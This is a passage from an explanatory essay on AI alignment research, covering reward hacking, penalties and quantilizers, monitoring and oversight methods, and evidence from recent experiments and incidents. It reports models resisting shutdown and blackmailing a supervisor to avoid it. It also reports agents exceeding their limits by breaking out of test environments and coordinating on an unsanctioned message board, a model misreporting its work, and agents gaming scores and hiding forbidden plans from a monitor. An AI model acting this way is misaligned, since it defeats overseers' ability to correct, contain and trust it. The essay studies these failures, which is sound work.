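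Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that whether this penalty works depends on how rare extreme errors are. They treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose a model raises its average score by about 10 points by occasionally giving an overrated response. It could give responses overrated by 1,000 points 1% of the time, or by a million points 0.001% of the time. In the heavy-tailed case below, the original model gives a response overrated by more than *t* points with probability 1/*t*³, and in the light-tailed case with probability e<sup>−*t*</sup>.

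| Size of error | Share of new model's responses | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the model can gain the same 10 points for an ever smaller penalty. Its score can be arbitrarily high even though it behaves almost exactly like the original model and so is no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With a light tail, the penalty never becomes negligible.

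If the errors are also independent of the true value, optimising the imperfect reward raises the average true value exactly as much as optimising a perfect reward would under the same penalty. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each response's original probability by e<sup>score/β</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the score is the true value plus the error, this factor is the product of one factor for the true value and one for the error. When the two are independent, the error factor doesn't change the average true value. For example, if the true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, optimising with a penalty of strength ½ raises their average by 2.

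Light-tailed errors aren't enough if they depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the rest, its errors follow a bell curve centred on 0. A response that scores 10 is then far more likely to be middling and overrated than excellent. However high a score the developers demand, the responses that reach it have an average true value below 1. Kwa and colleagues say that this average falls to 0 as the demanded score rises. It approaches 1 instead, because among the responses the proxy can misjudge, those worth almost 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but their point still holds.

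They also examined two fairly small, openly available reward models. The scores for tens of thousands of sampled texts looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. A language model that used the best text they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03 points, for a KL divergence of about 13, which is too little to make this kind of cheating worthwhile. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

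Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues had found that heavy optimisation against small reward models eventually makes responses worse. If the tails are light, the most likely explanation, which Kwa and colleagues favour, is that the errors aren't independent of the true value. The encouraging theorem, which assumes they are, therefore probably doesn't describe real reward models. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce new errors. For example, if a trading program's reward stops falling at a certain loss, the program gets the same reward for losing that much as for bankrupting its owner.

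### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a less demanding standard for the proxy and a different penalty. The proxy need only correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under a base policy. Average speed, for instance, correlates with short journey times when people drive normally. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy scores lower on the true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the kitchen robot that hides the mess is hacking if the base policy was to clean, but not if it was to do nothing.

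The penalty compares how often the new policy and the base policy visit each situation and take each action there. For each situation and action, it divides the new policy's frequency by the base policy's, subtracts 1 and squares the result. The average of these squares over the base policy's behaviour is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If the new policy doubles the frequency of half of the base policy's behaviour and drops the other half, χ² is 1.

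Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising the proxy minus a penalty of this type guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. To see why, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let *r* be their correlation. The proxy then equals *r* times the true reward plus a remainder, which has a variance of 1 − *r*² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can profit from the remainder only by changing how often it does things, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits this profit to √((1 − *r*²)χ²). The rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward, so

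true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*.

If the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward and the χ² divergence is 1, the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward can contribute at most 0.6 to the proxy gain. A proxy gain of 0.9 therefore guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the correlation is 0.3, the uncorrelated part could contribute up to 0.95, so a proxy gain of 0.9 doesn't guarantee any true gain.

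The χ² penalty also handles the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier table. As the overrated responses became rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003, but the χ² divergence rose from about 100,000 to about 100 million. The protection requires the errors to have finite variance, which is already necessary for the correlation to be defined.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on RLHF and on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control. In all four, penalising changes in how often the system visits each situation led to better true rewards than the usual penalty, which covers only changes in actions. A small change in action can lead to very different situations. For example, a slight but sustained change in steering can take a car out of its lane.

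To use the guarantee, designers must estimate the correlation, for example by asking people to judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and the base policy must already be acceptable. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The method therefore suits gradual improvements to known behaviour, but offers no assurance about a system that finds new ways to do a job. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a similar result for a proxy that people correct with feedback. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the repaired proxy is never worse than the reference policy.

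### Choosing at random among good plans

Another way to limit optimisation is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those people would make, ranks the plans by the proxy, and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a stock-trading program that maximises its winnings regardless of whether it crashes the market.

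The quantilizer's limit on harm takes one line to prove. If a plan *a* has probability *p*(*a*) in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability *p*(*a*)/*q* if it is in the best fraction, and never otherwise. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm the plan does, which is at least zero. Then

expected harm = Σ<sub>best plans</sub> *c*(*a*) × *p*(*a*)/*q* ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ<sub>all plans</sub> *c*(*a*) × *p*(*a*).

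The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, whatever is wrong with the proxy. If one human trading plan in a million would crash the market, a quantilizer that picks at random from the best 1% causes a crash at most once in 10,000 choices on average. A program that always picks the most profitable plan could cause one every time.

In return, the quantilizer gives up some performance, though often not much. If the plans' proxy scores follow a bell curve, the best 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Picking from the best one in a million raises this average only to about 5, but multiplies the limit on harm by 10,000. A higher proxy score may not mean a higher true value, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors have a sufficiently heavy tail and are independent of the true value, very strict selection picks mostly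 overrated plans, whose average true value is no higher than the trusted distribution's.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a system quantilizes each step separately. Picking from the better half of the options at each of 20 steps can make a harmful sequence about a million times more likely, since 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million. A designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but then needs a trusted distribution of whole plans. Like a system under the χ² penalty, a quantilizer can't safely do what its trusted source almost never does, which limits its use for work that no human can do.

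### Rewards for not getting caught

All these methods rely on the reward reflecting what the agent actually did. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that because trainers miss some violations, rewards favour agents that obey rules only where someone would notice a breach. This is a more precise version of Lutz's worry that an AI may learn "Don't get caught".

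Their example is an email agent that negotiates deals and must not disclose private messages. Suppose a deal earns 10 points and a disclosure that reviewers notice loses 100. In 5 of every 100 training negotiations, only a disclosure can close the deal, and reviewers would miss the disclosure in 1 of those 5.

| Policy | Extra deals | Disclosures noticed | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never disclose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
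| Disclose whenever it closes a deal | 5 | 4 | −350 |
| Disclose only if nobody would notice | 1 | 0 | +10 |

The agent that discloses only when nobody would notice gets the highest reward, and its advantage grows if trainers increase the reward for deals. Baum and colleagues don't claim that every trained agent will behave this way, or that agents develop secret goals. An earlier paper, *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), took no position on which policy training would produce. A preference for simple policies favours the agent that always obeys, while a tendency to reuse existing skills favours the one that checks whether anyone is watching.

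The newer argument requires that training include tasks the agent can complete only through an unnoticed violation, and that the agent be able to tell when a violation would go unnoticed. In the example, the agent can expect to gain by disclosing only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. An agent that knew only the average chance, 80%, would expect to lose 70 points by disclosing and would do better to obey.

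Trainers can influence both conditions. If they gave the agent 10 points for honestly reporting that no legitimate deal is possible, it would gain nothing by disclosing, though it might then give up too soon. Baum and colleagues recommend rewarding agents for stopping and handing a decision back, but warn that this makes violations rarer without ruling them out. Random audits also help. If reviewers checked a random fifth of all negotiations and recognised every disclosure in them, a disclosure would lose the agent 20 points on average, more than the 10 it would gain from a deal.

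Baum and colleagues' other main objection is that a reward can teach a rule only by penalising violations, and a large enough gain outweighs any penalty, even if reviewers notice every violation. Designers can respond by capping what a task can earn, as Nayebi does, so that no gain exceeds the penalty. Baum and colleagues accept that a strict lexicographic ordering would have this effect, but it would still count only the violations that trainers notice.

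Baum and colleagues argue that even when developers give models written rules to read and reason about, training still determines whether a model follows them everywhere or only where it is rewarded for doing so. They acknowledge that training on worked examples or explanatory documents doesn't penalise violations, so the part of their argument about penalties doesn't apply to it. Such training also doesn't settle how the model behaves when it thinks nobody will notice.

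Baum and colleagues also claim that behavioural tests can't provide any estimate of how an agent acts when nobody would notice, because recording a violation means noticing it. Staged tests do have this weakness, since an agent may recognise them. But the claim is too strong for random audits of real use. If reviewers decide which negotiations to check by tossing a coin after each one ends, the agent can't behave better in the ones they check. Three thousand clean audits would show, with 95% confidence, that the agent discloses in fewer than about 0.1% of all its negotiations. Such audits work only for violations that reviewers can recognise in the records, and only while the agent can't alter those records. The argument still holds for violations that nobody recognises.

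For rules that no gain should override, they recommend making violations impossible instead of just penalising them. The email agent could write freely to approved recipients, but a message to anyone else would wait for human approval. This works whether or not the agent thinks anyone is watching, and engineers can test the approval gate directly. The gate wouldn't stop the agent from paraphrasing a private message in an email to an approved recipient. To catch that, designers would need a trained classifier that recognises disclosures, and an agent under pressure to close deals would have a reason to look for the classifier's mistakes.

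## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

No experiment can prove that a problem has no solution, because it only tests the systems and methods that someone has tried. If a training method fails on thirteen models, another method might still work. Similarly, if a model accepts shutdown a thousand times, this shows that the model accepts it in that situation, but not that there is a general procedure for building such models. The behaviour of current systems is better evidence about whether present methods work, and whether those methods are improving as fast as the systems they have to control.

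### Shutdown in the middle of a job

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they received a notice that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

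Clearer instructions helped some models more than others. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that models should comply even if this interfered with the task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

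Thorstad also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on why models resist. The team ran several versions of a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
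| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown request comes after the job is finished | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. If these models had a strong drive to survive, the warning about replacement should have made them resist. The team concluded that the models were trying to finish the task and that it was unclear to them which instruction took priority. Gemini's written reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. A member of Schlatter's team later agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete the task.

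This explanation still leaves cause for concern, because a model that disables a shutdown script to finish some maths problems is acting much like the delivery robot that avoids a noon shutdown to deliver more parcels. It is encouraging that a clear order took priority over the task, but that order mentioned shutdown explicitly, and operators can't list in advance every other unwanted step that might help an agent finish a job.

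Another experiment is harder to explain as a conflict between instructions. Thorstad describes how Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one variant, the models had no assigned goal and the emails said that their replacement would have the same priorities, but most models still resorted to blackmail. The researchers couldn't tell how much a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up each contributed.

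Thorstad gives four reasons why Schlatter's results don't show that future systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe:

- The task involved no significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, which people already considered unusually risky.
- Further clarification removed the resistance in the models that DeepMind tested.

The first two are right. The third is weaker, because all three of the most capable models resisted before they received clear instructions, and the concern is about systems more capable still. The fourth shows that the behaviour can be fixed in this setting, but a thousand runs without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only for that test. None of these results supports a claim of impossibility, since a few sentences in a prompt removed most of the problem.

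### Agents that exceeded their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages while trying to do well on the test. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

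Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in July in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, and mistakes in setting up the environments contributed to the incidents.

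People disagree about whether such incidents reveal anything about the models' goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's assessment of the incidents calls the behaviour misalignment. It found no single root cause and says that audits before release gave no warning of a problem this severe. It also found that biased reasoning had decreased in successive models, probably because of changes in training.

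A faulty set-up explains how an agent could reach a real system, but not why it carried on once it got there. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants developers to investigate which "motives" drove the worst ones and how training produced them. Until someone answers those questions, the incidents show that present training doesn't reliably keep capable agents within their limits, but not that no training could do so.

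Results are also mixed from one model to the next. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 essay, observes that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to match the rising stakes. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings could be correct, because they come from different tests, and whether a model counts as "better aligned" depends on which tests are chosen.

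The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

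According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. But the two aims are compatible, since a delivery robot that reaches a closed gate can ring the bell and ask instead of giving up or breaking the lock. Asking takes people's time, as it does in Nayebi's design. OpenAI had to train a model to recognise when to ask, and one failed attempt is weak evidence about whether this can be done.

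The shelving was partly a success, because OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model. Mint also reported another incident, on 20 September, with similarly mixed results. A different OpenAI model, still in training, reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be working offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The shutdown worked, but a faster or more harmful system could have done a great deal in that time.

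### Failures that AI can help to fix

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026, is the strongest recent evidence that present methods can work. It covers ten kinds of failure that have public tests, including deception, reward hacking, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the problem out of a small language model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and used the score to plan their next attempt, continuing for up to 48 hours.

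The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, so the agents had to improve on all of them. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score only 34%, and a method that made no progress on one test would score zero.

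According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, their leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for just one test, the improvement didn't generalise, which fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results on incomplete proxies.

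Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours to propose ideas. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans couldn't see their results and try again, whereas the agents made roughly 150 attempts at each failure. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

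For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the agents' best result, averaged over several runs, and the second is the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The safety improvements may also have reduced the models' general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged these abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten of the winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why scores fell under all ten methods.

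Some of the agents cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, and in a few it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods was among the reported results. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents' written reasoning tended to reveal it, and warns that future models' reasoning may not.

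In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from an automated audit in which one AI system tries to tempt another into misbehaving by inventing situations. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, so the result may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere.

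The study is good evidence that training can correct bad behaviour when people can measure it, but it provides much less evidence about failures that nobody can measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no tests for new or rare failures, and that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

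### Leike's optimism and Hubinger's doubts

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who both work on alignment at Anthropic, draw different conclusions from similar evidence. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Several models worried him in early 2025 because they lied and cheated on tests. Fairly simple changes to training were enough to make later models do much better in automated audits. He reports that the rate of behaviour like the blackmail in the fictional company has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

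Leike thinks people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Since the model would be working at a human level in their own field, they could read and check its work. He argues that if humans could discover how to align a superintelligence, such a model could too. His plan offers a way to find a solution but assumes that one exists.

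A commenter on the post objects that automated researchers would share the same blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. Five independent reviewers would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but five copies of one model might all miss it in the same 20% of cases.

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but argues that developers have not yet encountered the hard parts of the problem. People can still read what models do and judge whether it is acceptable. The misaligned models found so far have been easy to recognise, often because they wrote down their bad intentions. He worries most about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for example by running a business. Such training rewards acquiring resources and influence, and a model that adopted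 these as goals could behave well in training to protect them. In 2024, he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%, and he still considers it the most serious threat.

He has become less worried about other things. He once gave a 5–10% chance that training a model to predict text would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment, and has since lowered this to 1–5%. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models low. But *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he wrote of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

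The lack of a plan for alignment doesn't prove that no plan could work. Hubinger thinks alignment may be about as hard as the Apollo programme, which succeeded, and he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as the great open problems of mathematics. Leike calls the alignment of superhuman models unsolved and reports little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers. Both want AI to do much of the research. They disagree mainly about how much evidence today's successes provide about systems whose work people can't check.

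### What would tell the two views apart

A falling rate of detected misbehaviour can't settle this disagreement, because it could mean that models misbehave less or that they hide it better. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and auditors catch 80% of these cases, so the detected rate is 8%. After further training, the detected rate falls to 1%. The true rate is now 1.25% if auditors still catch 80% of cases, but it is still 10% if they now catch only 10%.

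The evidence on which of these is happening is mixed. Leike reports that Anthropic removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. The resulting model recognised them less often and also misbehaved less, the opposite of what one would expect if it had been behaving well only for the auditors. In lectures in late 2026, however, Christiano argued that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that developers can't yet rely on any of the proposed fixes (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

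Researchers can measure how much auditors miss by planting flaws in models and asking auditors who don't know what the flaws are to find them. If auditors kept finding the flaws as models became more capable, this would support Leike's view. If their success rate fell, low rates of detected misbehaviour would be weak evidence that models behave well. Hubinger recommends building such models and also examining what happens inside them, since a more capable model may get better at acting well in tests without getting better at hiding its internal reasoning.

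Another experiment would be to train a model in a closed setting on long tasks that reward gaining resources and influence, and see whether it still accepts correction. Hubinger thinks researchers can probably begin to study this now with specially built models. If models still accepted correction after increasingly long training of this kind, his main worry would become less plausible. If they repeatedly stopped accepting it despite the usual remedies, Leike's experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to later ones.

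Before each release, developers could also record what they expect a model to do, based on their audits, and compare this with what it then does. Audits have had mixed results so far. OpenAI's tests caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's newer models had stopped blackmailing people in tests, but its audits didn't show that its models might access real computers without authorisation. This supports Hubinger's view that good results in familiar tests don't reliably carry over to new situations. However, the agents in the Hugging Face incident left thousands of messages for investigators to read, so the incident isn't an example of the well-hidden misalignment that worries him most.

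## What partial answers count as progress?

People need some idea of what a full answer would achieve to judge a partial one. Carlsmith starts from two goals. One is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that act against the intentions of their users and designers end up as the dominant actors on the planet. The other is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. He calls achieving both "victory". Keeping control but giving up the benefits is a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

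Carlsmith defines solving the alignment problem as building superintelligent agents and safely using their main abilities, but this is only one way to reach victory. Nobody has built such agents, so people are still avoiding the problem, and they might get most of the benefits without building them. Those benefits could come from AI systems that don't act as agents, though perhaps more slowly, from agents only slightly better than humans, or from humans with enhanced brains.

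Solving the problem in this sense may not keep anyone safe for long. For example, a careful laboratory could succeed after a rival's system had already escaped. Carlsmith accepts this limitation because the laboratory would then have superintelligent help with later problems, including making the next generation of AI safe or finding out that nobody can. He thinks systems well short of superintelligence could provide some of this help. On his account, a method that made an AI trustworthy for a few kinds of research would be useful even if it failed for more powerful systems.

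### Five tests

A result can fall far short of victory and still be progress. Five questions help to decide whether it is:

1. *Assumptions.* Does it drop or weaken an assumption that earlier results needed?
2. *Scale.* Does it limit errors tightly enough to be useful at the scale on which people would use the system?
3. *Coverage.* Does it apply to a kind of system that people build or could build?
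4. *Remainder.* Is the part still unsolved easier than the original problem, or easier to measure?
5. *Durability.* Has it survived serious attempts to break it?

Assumptions matter because a guarantee doesn't apply when they are false. The off-switch game became more informative when researchers let the human make mistakes, even though the robot then deferred less often. Scale matters because a correct limit on errors can still be too loose to be useful. A guarantee of at most 1% errors is good enough for film recommendations, but it would allow 10,000 mistakes in a million payments. Coverage has to include systems that people could build, because otherwise every proposal for a new design would fail this test.

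Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, gives a good reason to work on a well-chosen part of the alignment problem. Researchers who solve that part have made progress. Those who get stuck on it would probably have got stuck on the full problem too, and they now have an easier problem to work on.

Proofs need testing as much as software does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it relied on a faulty definition. Three of the six authors found and repaired the error. Durability is the only test every result must pass, because a false theorem proves nothing. The other four tests are matters of degree, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another.

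Two earlier results show how the tests work: Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee for a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward, and the theorem that no program can correctly judge the safety of every program.

| Test | Guarantee for a correlated proxy | No universal safety checker |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Needs a correlation, not a proxy that ranks every policy correctly | Shows which demand to drop: that the checker handle every program |
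| Scale | Useful for small changes in behaviour, empty for large ones | Doesn't address small error rates |
| Coverage | Any system with an acceptable base policy | Idealised programs with unlimited time and memory |
| Remainder | Estimating a correlation, which people can do by sampling | Building systems that come with a proof, which still needs a specification |
| Durability | Short proof from a standard inequality, and good results in four experiments | Proof has stood since 1953 |

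The guarantee is weakest for long replies. If training changes a language model's choice of each token by a χ² divergence of only 0.01, the changes compound over a 1,000-token reply to a divergence of 1.01<sup>1000</sup> − 1, or about 21,000. With a correlation of 0.8, the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward could then contribute up to 87 standard deviations, far more than any plausible gain. The penalty still worked well in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with language models, but the formula doesn't explain why it would work for long replies.

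The theorem about checkers doesn't solve the problem, but it shows researchers where not to look for a solution. Brcic and Yampolskiy consider this the main use of such theorems. They also conclude that the theorems from logic and computability rule out only 100% guarantees, so methods with a small, known chance of error may still be possible.

### An impossibility theorem that helped

An impossibility theorem is most useful when its proof shows researchers what to change. One example comes from debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for training AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue for opposing answers and a human picks the winner. The method assumes that one of the models argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked in *How to Avoid Debate* whether a person could do without this assumption by questioning a single untrusted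 model.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no method can do this efficiently for every task that draws on outside judgements. Suppose an AI system reviews a contract with 10,000 clauses and reports that all of them are acceptable, but only a lawyer can tell whether a clause is acceptable. If just one isn't, a lawyer who checks 100 clauses at random has only a 1% chance of finding it.

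The lawyer fails here because the claim depends on every answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore turned to robust tasks, whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers changes. Suppose the system instead claims that most clauses favour the client, and the correct verdict would stay the same if any 5% of the answers changed. To support a false verdict, the system must get more than 5% of the answers wrong. A lawyer who checks 100 answers at random will then find no wrong ones less than 0.6% of the time. The number of checks needed depends on the 5%, not on the length of the contract. The rest of the method checks that the verdict follows from the answers.

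*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes by returning the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. In the paper's experiment, the judgements came from a simple program that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. The checker typically needed about 76 judgements, compared with up to 67 million for a direct calculation, and had about one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. It saved time only on tasks with more than about seven million judgements. The guarantee also fails if the system can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind, such as the unsanctioned message board that the agents had in the Hugging Face incident.

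This work removes a doubtful assumption and gives limits that hold at scale, but it leaves out many of the questions that matter most for safety. Whether a contract contains one ruinous clause, or a program one back door, can depend on a single answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers, but it doesn't make such questions robust. If five lawyers judge each of 10,000 clauses, changing three of the 50,000 answers can still reverse the verdict.

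### False progress

Some results look like progress but only restate the hard part of the problem. Melo and colleagues' design is safe if its judge captures what people want, but building such a judge is most of the original problem. Replacing one problem with another is still useful if the new one is smaller, as it is when designers have to specify only shutdown rather than everything people value. A useful test is whether a result lets someone build or measure something they couldn't before.

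Other results depend on a condition that no real system meets. Nayebi's guarantee for repeated rounds, for example, holds only for extremely impatient agents. Such a theorem may still be a useful step if someone later relaxes the condition, but until then it offers no protection.

A method can also succeed only on tests it was unlikely to fail. For example, a program that can't reach its off switch will pass every test of whether it allows shutdown. Experiments on debate have a milder form of this weakness. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) report in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but that this benefit hasn't carried over to settings with little or no such gap. A debater who has read a text that the judge hasn't can help just by quoting it. It is harder to help a judge who has all the information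 but can't follow the reasoning.

### When no single mistake matters

Christiano proposed low-stakes alignment as a subproblem where researchers could clearly tell whether they had succeeded. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to retrain it. A program that suggests recipes would probably qualify, but one that controls a nuclear reactor would not.

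Low stakes remove one of the main difficulties, which is that a system may behave badly in situations its training didn't include. Developers can train the system on those situations as they arise, so it improves before the damage adds up. The remaining task is to find a reward that reflects what people want.

Let *D* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most a constant times

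*D* × *k* × √*T*.

If *D* is 1 point and *k* is 100, this comes to 0.1 points per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 over 100 million, ignoring the constant. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simpler models than neural networks. Christiano expects similar limits to hold for neural networks, but his argument is informal. If a single decision could lose a billion points, the limit would be meaningless because it would exceed anything at stake.

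A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Things could still go badly wrong if people understood none of the steps. The setting also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, so it takes some control over them for granted.

Developers still lack a good reward for work that people can't judge. It therefore seems premature to say, as one reader later did, that existing techniques are good enough to call low-stakes alignment solved.

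### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Developers can also combine partial answers into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

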